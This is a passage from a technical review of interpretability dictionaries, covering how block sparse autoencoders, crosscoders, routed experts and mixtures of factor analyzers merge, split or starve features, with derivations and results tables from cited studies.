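A group can be active on thousands of inputs and still represent the data badly. It may be selected for inputs that another group would fit better, combine several unrelated features, use only a few of its dimensions, or capture only part of a feature. Counts of dead groups reveal none of these failures, and reconstruction error often doesn't either, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation accurately while dividing its features wrongly among the groups.

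### When larger groups win the selection

Features differ in dimension, so making every group the same size seems wasteful. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore trained a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional groups. Half of their 128 synthetic features are line segments and half are curved shapes such as circles and helices. According to the recipe that Fel and colleagues give for such data, this mix supplies exactly two groups for every feature of each size. It needs 474 decoder directions, whereas 256 three-dimensional groups would need 768.

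Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether training would sort the features into blocks of matching size, and it did not. Under the ordinary norm gate, three-dimensional blocks had larger norms on average, and the top-$k$ rule often selected them. Most segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and the curved features collapsed. Dividing each norm by its expected scale, $\sqrt{b}$, reversed the bias, so that one-dimensional blocks were selected far too often. Subtracting an adjustable penalty proportional to block size failed in a similar way. Training also failed to sort the features when they replaced the top-$k$ rule with JumpReLU, which keeps any unit that exceeds a learned threshold, and penalised the number of active units.

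They don't explain why the bias reversed, but the tails of Gaussian distributions could produce it. The explanation that follows is a calculation, not a measurement on their dictionaries. They used the Grassmannian variant, in which all encoder directions have the same length, so before training the coordinates of every block are roughly Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Take that standard deviation as the unit. A block of size $b$ then passes a cutoff $c$ with probability

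$$\Pr\!\big(\chi^2_b > c^2\big) \ \text{ for the plain norm}, \qquad \Pr\!\big(\chi^2_b > b\,c^2\big) \ \text{ for the norm divided by } \sqrt{b}.$$

| Block size, $b$ | Plain norm above 3 | Norm divided by $\sqrt{b}$ above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.24% |
| 2 | 1.11% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 2.93% | 0.031% |

With the plain norm, a three-dimensional block passes the gate about 11 times as often as a one-dimensional block. Dividing the norm by $\sqrt{b}$, where $b$ is the block's dimension, reverses this, and the one-dimensional block passes about 40 times as often as the three-dimensional one. The division makes the typical norms about equal, but only extreme values pass the gate, and an average of three squares reaches an extreme value much less often than a single square does.

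In the experiment, the gate selected four of 256 blocks. An average of four blocks pass at a cutoff of about 2.9 for the plain norm and 2.2 for the divided norm. At those cutoffs, the three-dimensional blocks, which make up 35% of the dictionary, would account for about 77% of the selected blocks under the plain norm and only 5% under the divided norm.

A smaller divisor would be fairer at the start of training. If one-dimensional blocks pass on 2% of inputs, dividing the norm of a three-dimensional block by about 1.35, instead of 1.73, gives it the same pass rate. But once a block has learned a feature, its norm depends mainly on the size of that feature, and Fel and colleagues' recipe gives all features the same average size. Dividing the norm at all would then put the larger blocks at a disadvantage.

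Unequal tails are probably not the whole problem, because a well-chosen size penalty could also roughly equalise the initial pass rates. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than an ordinary one if every feature were in a suitable block. They argue that training doesn't reach that arrangement because features settle into blocks during the first epochs. Moving a feature to another block would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent leaves the feature where it is.

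*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trains block dictionaries on models that control robots and uses another correction. It multiplies each block's norm by the Frobenius norm of its decoder (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so a block can't gain an advantage by having large coordinates and a small decoder. This works for blocks of equal size, as in that study, but in a mixed dictionary it would worsen the bias toward larger blocks, because the Frobenius norm of $b$ perpendicular directions of length 1 is $\sqrt{b}$.

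### Several features in one group

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixed sizes because their three-dimensional blocks sometimes merged features, in some cases covering three separate linear features with one block. The reconstruction loss does not discourage this. A block whose directions line up with three linear features can reconstruct whichever one is present. When two of them occur together, the block uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

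Utilization does not reveal the problem. If the three merged features are equally common and equally strong, the variance spreads evenly over the block's dimensions, so its utilization is 1, while a block that correctly represents a single segment has a utilization of only 0.33.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* gives a better test. Under this test, a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if it does not break down into lower-dimensional features that are independent or do not occur together. Three merged segments fail because their coordinates mostly lie along three separate lines, one for each feature. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other under any choice of axes.

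The distinction is harder to draw for real activations. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found a six-dimensional group that responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. They present it as an example of a group organising related values. But a single token rarely names both a weekday and a month, so the group could also be a merger of several smaller features.

Chang and Krutsylo found signs of merging in image data. For each group, they took the six image regions with the strongest responses and used language models to judge whether fixed pairs of them shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material. By this test, 93.4% of pairs from guided groups shared a meaning, compared with only 67.9% from vanilla groups trained with the same object losses. These dictionaries had just 75 groups, so some merging was probably unavoidable.

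Ordinary SAEs have a related problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that a latent can mix in parts of correlated features when the SAE is narrower than the number of features in the data, and that the mixing gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Merging in blocks doesn't require a shortage of units, since Jerpelea and Ananthram had twice as many blocks as features. Merging may also be easier to undo, because each feature can keep its own direction inside the block, while hedging combines features in a single direction.

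An incentive to merge features doesn't guarantee that training will merge them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, where one feature occurs only if another is present. In the two-feature case, the best possible solution merges such features. None of the runs merged any, but none recovered all the true features either. Most learned directions remained far from the true ones, even though the reconstructions were nearly perfect. We therefore need measured rates of merging for blocks, but Jerpelea and Ananthram report only examples.

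Merging can be especially misleading in a crosscoder, which researchers use to find out which features two models share. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's block version, both models' activations contribute to one set of coordinates, but each model has its own decoder:

$$z = \Pi_k\big(x^A E^A + x^B E^B\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = \sum_g z_g D^A_g, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_g z_g D^B_g .$$

Here $\Pi_k$ is the norm gate. A test of this design used 64 synthetic features common to both models and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B in the same block. Checking only whether both decoders used the block would then lead to the wrong conclusion that the models shared a feature.

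A single latent can't easily merge features in this way because both decoders multiply the same number, so the two features would have to occur together and at the same strength. A three-dimensional block can use two coordinates for a circle found only in model A and the third for a segment found only in model B, with each decoder set to zero on the other model's coordinates. Merging is most favorable when the dimensions of the two features add up to no more than $b$.

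To reduce mergers, Jerpelea and Ananthram use dedicated feature columns, a method from earlier crosscoder research. Before training, they divide the blocks into a shared pool, a pool for model A and a pool for model B. They then set model A's decoder to zero throughout model B's pool, and vice versa. A block in an exclusive pool can affect only one model, so it cannot combine features from both. Mergers became much rarer on the synthetic data, although blocks in the shared pool can still produce them.

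A block's place in an exclusive pool is weak evidence that its feature is exclusive to that model. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained the divided crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model, and compared it with dictionaries trained on each model alone. Of the blocks in the DINOv3 dictionary that had a match in the crosscoder, 73% matched one in the DINOv3-only pool. But when they compared the two single-model dictionaries directly, they found that truly private blocks were rare.

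### Groups that use too few dimensions

Fel and colleagues measured how much of each block their dictionaries used on DINOv3 activations. Utilization fell with larger blocks, and it fell much faster for the group-lasso variant than for the other two.

| Variant | Utilization at $b = 16$ | Equivalent effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla and Grassmannian | about 0.6 to 0.66 | 9.6 to 10.6 |
| Group lasso | about 0.17 | 2.7 |

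They attribute the low figure to the group lasso's shrinkage, which concentrates each block on a few directions. Weak directional gradients in groups just above the threshold may also contribute by slowing the learning of additional dimensions.

The penalty itself may also favour fewer dimensions. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels describes an extreme case from work with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They trained SAEs on synthetic data made from 1,600 ellipses in a 200-dimensional space, with a penalty on the sum of the group norms. Each group had two latents, but both learned the same direction.

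Duplicating a direction lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Suppose a group has to contribute an amount $c$ along a direction of length 1. If one latent does this alone, the group norm is $c$. If two identical latents contribute half each, the norm is

$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{c}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{c}{2}\Big)^2} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\,c .$$

The penalty falls by 29%, but the group loses its second dimension. With $b$ copies, the norm falls to $c/\sqrt{b}$, so the penalty favors duplication more strongly in larger groups.

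Engels and his colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty on positive dot products between different decoder directions in the same group:

$$\sum_g \sum_{i \neq j} \max\big(0,\; d_{g,i} \cdot d_{g,j}\big).$$

The directions in each group then became perpendicular. This solved the duplication, although several groups still learned the same ellipse.

Limiting the size of the whole decoder block, as Fel and colleagues do in their vanilla variant, would remove the reward for copying a direction. But combined with a group-norm penalty, it would create another reason to use fewer dimensions. Representing a second axis would require shortening the decoder along the first, which would make the coordinates there larger. For a feature with 90% of its variance on one axis and 10% on another, covering both axes instead of only the larger one raises the root-mean-square group norm by a third, even with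 the best division of decoder length. This result is calculated from the objective, and it applies to the group-lasso variant only if its decoder has the same limit.

Low utilization can also reflect the data. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 features are roughly three-dimensional, because the average stable rank of their blocks stayed between two and four even at $b = 16$. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest axis, and it gives less weight to weak axes than the effective rank does. If one axis of a 16-dimensional block has a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 but the effective rank is 11.5. The vanilla and Grassmannian blocks may therefore have a few strong dimensions and many weak ones, and neither measure shows whether the weak ones represent the feature or fit leftovers from other features.

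The 16-dimensional blocks in the robot study had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than on DINOv3. The difference suggests that the number of dimensions a block uses depends partly on the data, although the studies also differed in how they selected blocks.

A simple feature can fill more dimensions than expected. Fel and colleagues trained 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, an older image model, and found one that represents the orientation of curves. Orientation varies around a circle, which lies in two dimensions, but a simple circle accounted for only 59% of the block's variance. A pattern that repeats twice per full turn accounted for another 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. Each pattern needs its own plane, so the three together fill six dimensions.

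If the variance divides evenly within each plane, the effective rank is between 6 and 7 and the utilization is about 0.4. To check that the extra patterns were real, the block was given a pure circular signal with added noise, and the second and third patterns then had only 0.04% of the variance each. The block did not need more than half of its capacity, but forcing it into two dimensions would have removed structure that the network represents.

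Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether their nuclear-norm penalty could adapt groups to features of different dimensions. They created activations from 128 synthetic features with one to eight dimensions each and trained 128 groups of width ten, with eight active per input. They compared training runs that were identical except for the penalty.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
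| Effective rank for one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Effective rank for eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Explained variance | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Effective rank here is Dalili and Mahdavi's weight-based measure. The penalty lowered it by almost three dimensions in groups for the simplest features and by almost none in groups for the most complex, as we would expect if the adaptation were useful. By contrast, Fel and colleagues' group-lasso blocks left more error than their other variants, which suggests that some of the dimensions the blocks lost would have been useful.

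The adaptation was far from complete, since groups for one-dimensional features still used 4.2 dimensions on average. The average includes only active groups that captured at least half of their matched feature, so it would have excluded a group for an eight-dimensional feature that had collapsed to three dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty mostly left successful groups intact, but not how often it caused others to collapse.

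### One feature divided among several groups

Splitting has an obvious cause in ordinary SAEs, where extra latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a curved feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots}\ \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

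where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it. If the loss on a common curved feature keeps falling slowly, extra latents may reduce the total more by refining that feature than by representing rare ones. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and his colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on synthetic shapes that also varied in radius, the benefit of extra latents ended early.

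Groups should remove this incentive to split features, because a group with enough dimensions can reconstruct a whole feature and a second group adds nothing. Jerpelea and Ananthram still found features split across three-dimensional blocks, although none of the features needs more than three dimensions. Each feature was captured by a single block in at least one of ten training runs with different random seeds, so one block could learn any given feature, but which features split changed from run to run.

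Changing the number of blocks did not prevent features from splitting across blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. Raising the number of active blocks made the splitting worse. Every sample contained four features, and with eight active blocks, no feature stayed within a single block.

Jerpelea and Ananthram studied how splits develop by tracking 83 pairs of blocks that had divided a feature between them. In each pair, both blocks began to specialise in the same feature around the third epoch. Their subspaces first became more alike, reaching about twice the overlap of random pairs, and then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, leaving each block with a different part of the feature's dimensions.

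They suggest that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axes. Each block then learns only from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between them. Once each represents something the other misses, removing either would raise the loss. The auxiliary loss for inactive blocks doesn't seem to cause the splitting, since they found no significant effect when they tested it.

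The gradients may explain why a split can last when both blocks are active together. Their sum already reconstructs the feature, so none of it is left in the residual for either block to learn. If only one block is active, the missing part stays in the residual, and the gradient pushes that block to learn the whole feature. This explanation fits the result with eight active blocks, where there was room for two blocks per feature. It fits less well with four active blocks, because the split pairs were active together only somewhat more often than chance. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why those splits persist.

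Splits can also be hard to detect from the decoder. In one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, Dalili and Mahdavi compared the 500 most active groups and found that only 0.16% of pairs had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This indicates that few of these groups are near-duplicates, but it does not rule out splitting, because the two halves of a split feature can be nearly perpendicular.

Their synthetic experiments show that splitting features across groups that are too small can reduce the variance explained. Each input contained four features, and the gate kept four groups. With groups of width 16, the dictionary explained 95.6% of the variance of 16-dimensional features. With groups of width eight, each of these features needed two of the four groups the gate could keep, and the explained variance fell to 83.0%.

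Jerpelea and Ananthram designed a selection rule, Tournament Top-K, to stop pairs of blocks from sharing a feature. For each sample, the rule considers the blocks in order of decreasing norm and compares each with those it has already accepted. If a block's overlap with an accepted block is above 0.1, the rule skips it and records a win for the accepted block. Otherwise it accepts the block, and it stops once it has $k$ blocks. The overlap measure counts only the directions that the blocks use.

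Suppose two blocks have split a helix between them. If their overlap is above 0.1, this rule prevents both from being active on the same sample. The stronger one wins each time and has to reconstruct the helix alone, so both gradually learn the whole shape. Their overlap then rises past a second threshold of 0.5, which pairs did not cross under ordinary training, and the block with more wins permanently takes precedence over the other.

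The rule needs two thresholds because many pairs of blocks overlap early in training and later settle on different features. For the same reason, it starts only after about 16 epochs, and losses at the lower threshold are reversible. If two blocks represent different features, losing an occasional contest should do little harm, and they can continue to develop separately.

On synthetic data with correlated features, Tournament Top-K raised the fraction of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. Changing the selection rule therefore removed more than half of the failures, which is strong evidence that the rule contributes to splitting. But Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds for data whose features lie in random, mostly separate subspaces. Real features may overlap for legitimate reasons, and the rule could then suppress one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram also don't report how many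 permanent losers found another feature and how many died.

Splitting was one of the problems that led Engels to doubt the approach. After adding the dot-product penalty, he and his colleagues still found several groups per ellipse, a problem they never really solved. They also trained a group SAE on synthetic data and shuffled its latents among the groups. Further training could not restore the correct groups, because the penalty rewards related latents for being in the same group but doesn't provide a way for them to move there gradually. Jerpelea and Ananthram had a similar problem when features settled into blocks of the wrong size.

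On GPT-2, group SAEs explained slightly more variance than ordinary ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and the latents within a group were often related. But the groups revealed little interesting multi-dimensional structure, and it still took many latents to represent the circles of weekdays and months. Versions with a top-$k$ rule worked badly. After three months, Engels concluded that he would not recommend the direction to anyone without a good idea of how to make it work.

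Some later results are more encouraging. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's correlated synthetic data, blocks recovered features with an average $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the best method of grouping SAE latents after training, although Engels had warned that ordinary SAEs with clustering might be hard to beat. Top-$k$ selection also works better in the newer dictionaries, perhaps partly because they allow negative coordinates. When Fel and colleagues gave another multi-dimensional dictionary signed coordinates and a norm gate, its $R^2$ on synthetic data rose from 0.71 to 0.85.

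Engels's more basic objections remain. A network may contain far more multi-dimensional structures than concepts, in which case a dictionary of limited size could reconstruct the activations well without isolating most of those structures. It is also hard to tell whether a group has found one multi-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features, as with the GPT-2 group for days, months, years and seasons. Splitting also occurs outside synthetic data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from dictionaries trained on real image models, they found that most features were divided among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

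## Why do experts and mixture components collapse?

Routed experts collapse because the experts a router already picks get most of the training, which raises their scores further. Components of a mixture model can get too little training in a similar way, since each learns in proportion to its responsibility for the data. But unlike a router, a probability density limits how much of the data one component can account for. Mixtures also have a problem with sums of features, which is unrelated to unused components.

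### How a router comes to favour one expert

Mixtures of experts date back to Jacobs and colleagues (1991), who used a gating network to divide a task among several subnetworks, each of which processed every input. Liu and colleagues trace the warnings about overused experts to Eigen and colleagues (2014) and Shazeer and colleagues (2017). Shazeer and colleagues made the routing sparse, which makes overuse more serious because an expert that the router doesn't pick gets no training.

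Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Experts* how the collapse unfolds. Random weights and random batches give the experts different scores before the first update. Experts with higher scores receive more inputs and larger gradients, so they become useful sooner, and the router then picks them more often. An expert whose initial score is too low on every input may never receive a gradient. In their image classifier with eight experts, a few experts took most of the inputs even though training included a load-balancing loss.

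The router's gradient can start this process even when the experts are equally good. Take a router that picks one expert $i$ and multiplies its output $y_i$ by its probability $p_i$, as the Switch SAE does. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = p_i y_i$ and the residual is $r = x - \hat{x}$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the router's scores $q$ by

$$\Delta q_i = 2\eta\,(r \cdot y_i)\,p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \Delta q_j = -2\eta\,(r \cdot y_i)\,p_i\,p_j \quad (j \neq i).$$

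Because $p_i$ is less than 1, the reconstruction tends to be too short early in training, which makes $r \cdot y_i$ positive. The gradient step then raises the score of the expert that the router picked and lowers the scores of all the others. The other experts never ran on this input, so the gradient contains no information about whether one of them would have done better.

Suppose two experts both return $0.2x$ for an activation $x$ of length 1, and a small initial difference gives them probabilities of 52% and 48%, so the first expert gets the input. If its output and the router's scores train at the same rate, repeated small steps on this activation raise its probability to 70% by the time the reconstruction is exact. The first expert then returns $1.43x$, which gives $x$ when multiplied by its probability of 0.70. The scores stop changing, and the second expert still returns $0.2x$.

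Router scores are linear in the activation, so an update made on one input also changes the scores for similar inputs. As with groups, a large average activation lets an expert that wins early raise its score on nearly all inputs, until the router's offset has removed that average.

### When an even split becomes unstable

Something has to work against this feedback if several experts are to stay in use. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, models the contest with two experts. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises in proportion to a feedback strength $a$, while both scores decay at rate $\gamma$. The difference $\delta$ between the two scores then follows

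$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{\delta}{2T} - \gamma\delta + h,$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how gradually the router responds to a difference in scores, and $h$ is any outside advantage for the first expert.

With no outside advantage, the even split is stable as long as $a \le 2\gamma T$. Above that threshold, any small difference grows until one expert has most of the inputs. If $\gamma$ and $T$ are both 1, the threshold is 2. At $a = 2.2$ the leading expert ends up with about 75% of the inputs, and at $a = 3$ with about 93%. To overtake the leader at $a = 3$, the other expert would need an outside advantage of more than 0.42. A much smaller advantage at the start could have determined which expert led, so the imbalance can outlast whatever caused it.

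For $N$ experts, Kiselev finds that the even split becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$. This threshold rises with the number of experts, but the same equations allow a collapsed state at much smaller $a$. With 128 experts and $\gamma = T = 1$, the even split is stable up to $a = 128$, while a state with one dominant expert is stable from about $a = 7.8$. At $a = 10$ both are stable, and the dominant expert would take 99.4% of the inputs. These figures are calculated from the equations, since Kiselev analyses only the two-expert case in full. They suggest that a router with many experts could stay balanced for a long time and then collapse after one large disturbance.

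The model leaves out a lot. It rewards an expert for being picked, whether or not it did well, and its scores don't depend on the input. Kiselev therefore trained a small network with two linear experts on data that follow a different line in each half. The router picked one expert per input, and Kiselev gradually varied a bias towards one of them. Without a balancing loss, the router soon sent almost everything to the favoured expert, and the error rose because one line had to fit both halves. The experiment shows a similar collapse in a trained router but doesn't test the predicted threshold.

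### Why a losing expert recovers slowly

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse softer routing, where the output is a weighted sum of all the experts' outputs. Each expert's gradient is proportional to its probability, so an expert with 1% probability learns at a hundredth of the full rate.

Its probability is also slow to rise. The softmax function makes the gradient on an expert's score roughly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. It then makes the effect of that score on the probability proportional to $p$ as well. For two experts, where the suppressed one has a constant advantage $A$ in the loss gradient, the result is

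$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2A\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

The table gives the time to reach a probability of 50% under this equation when $A = 1$. For comparison, the last column uses $dp/dt = A\,p(1-p)$, which has only one factor of $p$.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% | Time with one factor of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |

An expert whose probability falls to a tenth of its former value takes about ten times as long to recover, even though it is the better choice the whole time. Balancing the experts early therefore requires much less correction than balancing them late.

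Xu and colleagues also prove that this kind of collapse isn't permanent in their model. If the experts keep learning at any positive rate, the router settles with every probability above zero. But the proof assumes that all inputs have the same target, that each expert's output is a freely adjustable vector, and that every expert contributes to every output. With a router that picks only one expert, an expert that is never picked doesn't learn, and its score rises only when $r \cdot y_i$ is negative, meaning that the picked expert's output is too large or points the wrong way.

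### Experts need different strengths

Even a router without these delays will use only one expert if that expert is best on every input. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), which studies time-series models, makes this point about two experts, which both stay in use only if each has the lower loss on some inputs.

This condition may be hard to meet early in dictionary training. Each expert in a Switch SAE has hundreds of latents, and each can reduce its error fastest by learning the same high-variance directions as the others. The expert with the most training would then have the lowest error on almost every input. This is an inference from the mechanism, which could be tested by measuring each expert's error on inputs the router sent to other experts.

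*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* describes a second feedback loop. When a router reads a hidden layer that is still training, the gradient can reshape that layer in favour of the leading expert. Dictionaries avoid this loop if the router reads their inputs directly, because those inputs come from a frozen network.

Sending each input almost entirely to one expert isn't always a failure, because the router can still use all experts equally if different inputs go to different experts. Kiselev cites earlier work by Kang and Oh on classical mixtures, in which the experts all played the same role when training examples were scarce and divided up the inputs only after a critical number of examples. Experts have to become different to specialise, and the instability that allows this can also leave one expert with all the inputs.

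The separate router may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that conventional routed language models degenerate without a balancing constraint, whereas their own models without a separate router performed well. In those models, the weights that determine a block's score also do part of its computation, so the score can't change independently of that computation. A norm gate has the same property. But the models still used their blocks unevenly, so sharing weights in this way prevents poor performance better than it prevents imbalance.

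### How a mixture shares out the data

A mixture of factor analyzers has no separately trained router, because the responsibilities follow directly from the components' densities. With the weights $\pi_j$, centres $\mu_j$, loadings $W_j$ and shared noise $\Psi$ introduced earlier, the responsibility of component $j$ is

$$R_j(x) = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}, \qquad C_j = W_j W_j^\top + \Psi .$$

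The classical way to fit such a model is expectation–maximisation (EM). It first computes the responsibilities for all $N$ activations with the current parameters, and then refits each component to the data, counting each activation in proportion to its responsibility. One standard form of the update for the weight and centre is

$$N_j = \sum_{n} R_j(x_n), \qquad \pi_j \leftarrow \frac{N_j}{N}, \qquad \mu_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{n} R_j(x_n)\,x_n .$$

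The loadings follow from the covariance of the same weighted data around the new centre:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_n R_j(x_n)(x_n-\mu_j)(x_n-\mu_j)^\top, \qquad \beta_j = W_j^\top C_j^{-1},$$

$$W_j \leftarrow S_j\beta_j^\top\big(I - \beta_j W_j + \beta_j S_j \beta_j^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $\beta_j(x-\mu_j)$ is the model's best estimate of $x$'s coordinates in the component's subspace. The last line is a regression of the data on these estimates that accounts for their uncertainty.

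Shafran and colleagues instead use gradient descent to minimise the negative log-likelihood $L$. If the weights come from a softmax over scores $a_j$, the gradients for a batch of $B$ activations are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_j} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n} R_j(x_n)\, C_j^{-1}(x_n - \mu_j), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \pi_j - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n} R_j(x_n),$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n} R_j(x_n)\Big(C_j^{-1}(x_n-\mu_j)(x_n-\mu_j)^\top C_j^{-1} - C_j^{-1}\Big)W_j .$$

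### How components starve

The gradients for the centre and loadings both contain $R_j$, so a component with almost no responsibility for any activation barely moves. But gradient descent keeps lowering its weight, because the gradient for $a_j$ is then close to $\pi_j$, which is positive. The decrease slows as the weight approaches zero.

EM behaves differently because it divides by $N_j$, the sum of the component's responsibilities. A component whose responsibilities add up to only 0.001 still moves all the way to the weighted average of the activations, and it may then have the highest responsibility for some of them. But the same step lowers its weight to $0.001/N$. If its responsibilities all round to zero, the update becomes zero divided by zero, and the program has to handle the component separately.

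Responsibilities can become extremely small. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every dimension, and two components have equal weights and negligible loadings. For an activation 10 units from one centre and 15 from the other, the more distant component has a responsibility of

$$e^{-(15^2 - 10^2)/2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-28}.$$

Language-model activations have thousands of dimensions, so differences of this size are easy to reach. Most activations will therefore belong almost entirely to one component and give the others almost no gradient. A norm gate gives an inactive group exactly zero gradient, but the practical difference is small.

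A low weight does little harm compared with distance. If the more distant component's weight fell from 1% to one in a million, it could make up for the loss by moving from 15 units away to about 14.4. Components therefore get too little data mainly because they are in the wrong place. The feedback through their weights is weak, whereas a router's scores can keep reinforcing themselves regardless of what the experts have learned.

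### How a broad component absorbs inputs

A component that spreads over a large region can take activations that would otherwise have trained several narrower ones. Consider two components with the same centre and weight. The narrow one has standard deviation 1 in every direction, while the broad one has standard deviation 10 along each of its ten loading directions. For an activation that lies at distance $t$ from the centre within those directions, the log density of the broad component minus that of the narrow one is

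$$\underbrace{\frac{t^2}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{100}\Big)}_{\text{better fit far away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{10}{2}\ln 100}_{\text{cost of spreading out}} .$$

The penalty is about 23, so the broad component is favoured once $t$ exceeds 6.8. Typical activations from a region of that width lie about 32 units from the centre, so the broad component would take nearly all of them. The next update fits its loadings to these widely scattered activations, which keeps the component broad.

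The second term also protects the other components. A density has to integrate to 1, so a component that covers more space must have a lower density within it. A narrower component close to a dense cluster can therefore still be the most probable one for points in that cluster. A router has no equivalent constraint and can give one expert the highest score for every input.

In Shafran and colleagues' design, all components also share the same noise term, so each can broaden only along its ten loading directions. A component with its own noise term could broaden in every dimension.

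### What the large mixtures show

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components per mixture. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, which is only about 3,000 per component at the largest size.

They first placed the centres by running K-means on 4 million activations. This clustering method assigns each point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. They gave all components equal weights, drew the loadings at random and set the noise variance to 1. K-means should protect against starvation because it puts each centre at the average of some real activations.

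They compared this with two simpler ways to start, keeping the other settings the same.

| Starting centres | Steps to converge | Distance between trained centres (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian vectors | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 |
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 |

K-means reached the best likelihood, while random Gaussian centres often led to poor solutions. The distances between the random centres were still similar to one another after training. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space start out nearly equidistant, so many of these centres may have hardly moved, though centres can also move and remain almost as evenly spaced.

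Shafran and colleagues describe the training and compare the initialisations, but they don't report how many components ended up empty or how evenly the components divided the data. A count of the activations assigned to each component would show both.

Their interpretability results can't show whether any components have no assigned activations. They labelled a sample of components from the text contexts with a high density under each one, and almost all the components had a recognisable theme. But a component can have a high density at an activation that is assigned to another component with a higher density. A component with no assigned activations could therefore receive a sensible label.

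The same labels show that broad components are common and often meaningful. Some broad components cover themes such as films or emotions, while narrow ones cover a single word in different contexts. Most Llama components stayed broad even in the largest mixtures, whereas Gemma's became narrower as the number of components grew. A broad component is a sign of collapse only if it covers structure that other components should have represented separately.

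Reconstruction error fell as the mixtures grew, so at least some of the added components were useful. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 components reduced the squared error by 27% at Gemma's layer 6 and by 18% at layer 18, with most of the reduction achieved by 8,000 components. Unused components could explain the smaller gains after that, but so could the difficulty of covering a high-dimensional space with small regions.

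### Why a mixture fails on sums

A mixture can fail even when every component is in use. Fel and colleagues showed this on the kind of synthetic data described earlier, where each activation is the sum of four of 128 known features with the same average size.

The mixture here would need about 10.7 million components to give each combination its own region, as in the earlier example of months and languages, but the training set had only 300,000 samples. With fewer components, each one has to cover activations that have little in common.

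Each component could instead learn a single feature, but then the responsibilities prevent the mixture from adding the features up at full size. If one component has all the responsibility for an activation, the mixture reconstructs one of the four features and explains about 25% of the variance. If the four correct components share the responsibility equally, the mixture reconstructs each feature at a quarter of its true size, which explains $1 - (3/4)^2$, or 44%, of the variance. The mixture's overall $R^2$ in the experiment levelled off near 0.47, although its components could also have reached that level by covering more than one feature each.

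To measure how well each method isolated the features, Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence. They then calculated how much of the feature's contribution that block could reconstruct alone. For the ordinary SAE, which has no blocks, they used as many of the best-fitting latents as the feature had dimensions.

| Method | Average $R^2$ per feature |
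|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, decoded additively | 0.88 |
| SMixAE with two changes | 0.85 |
| SMixAE as published | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

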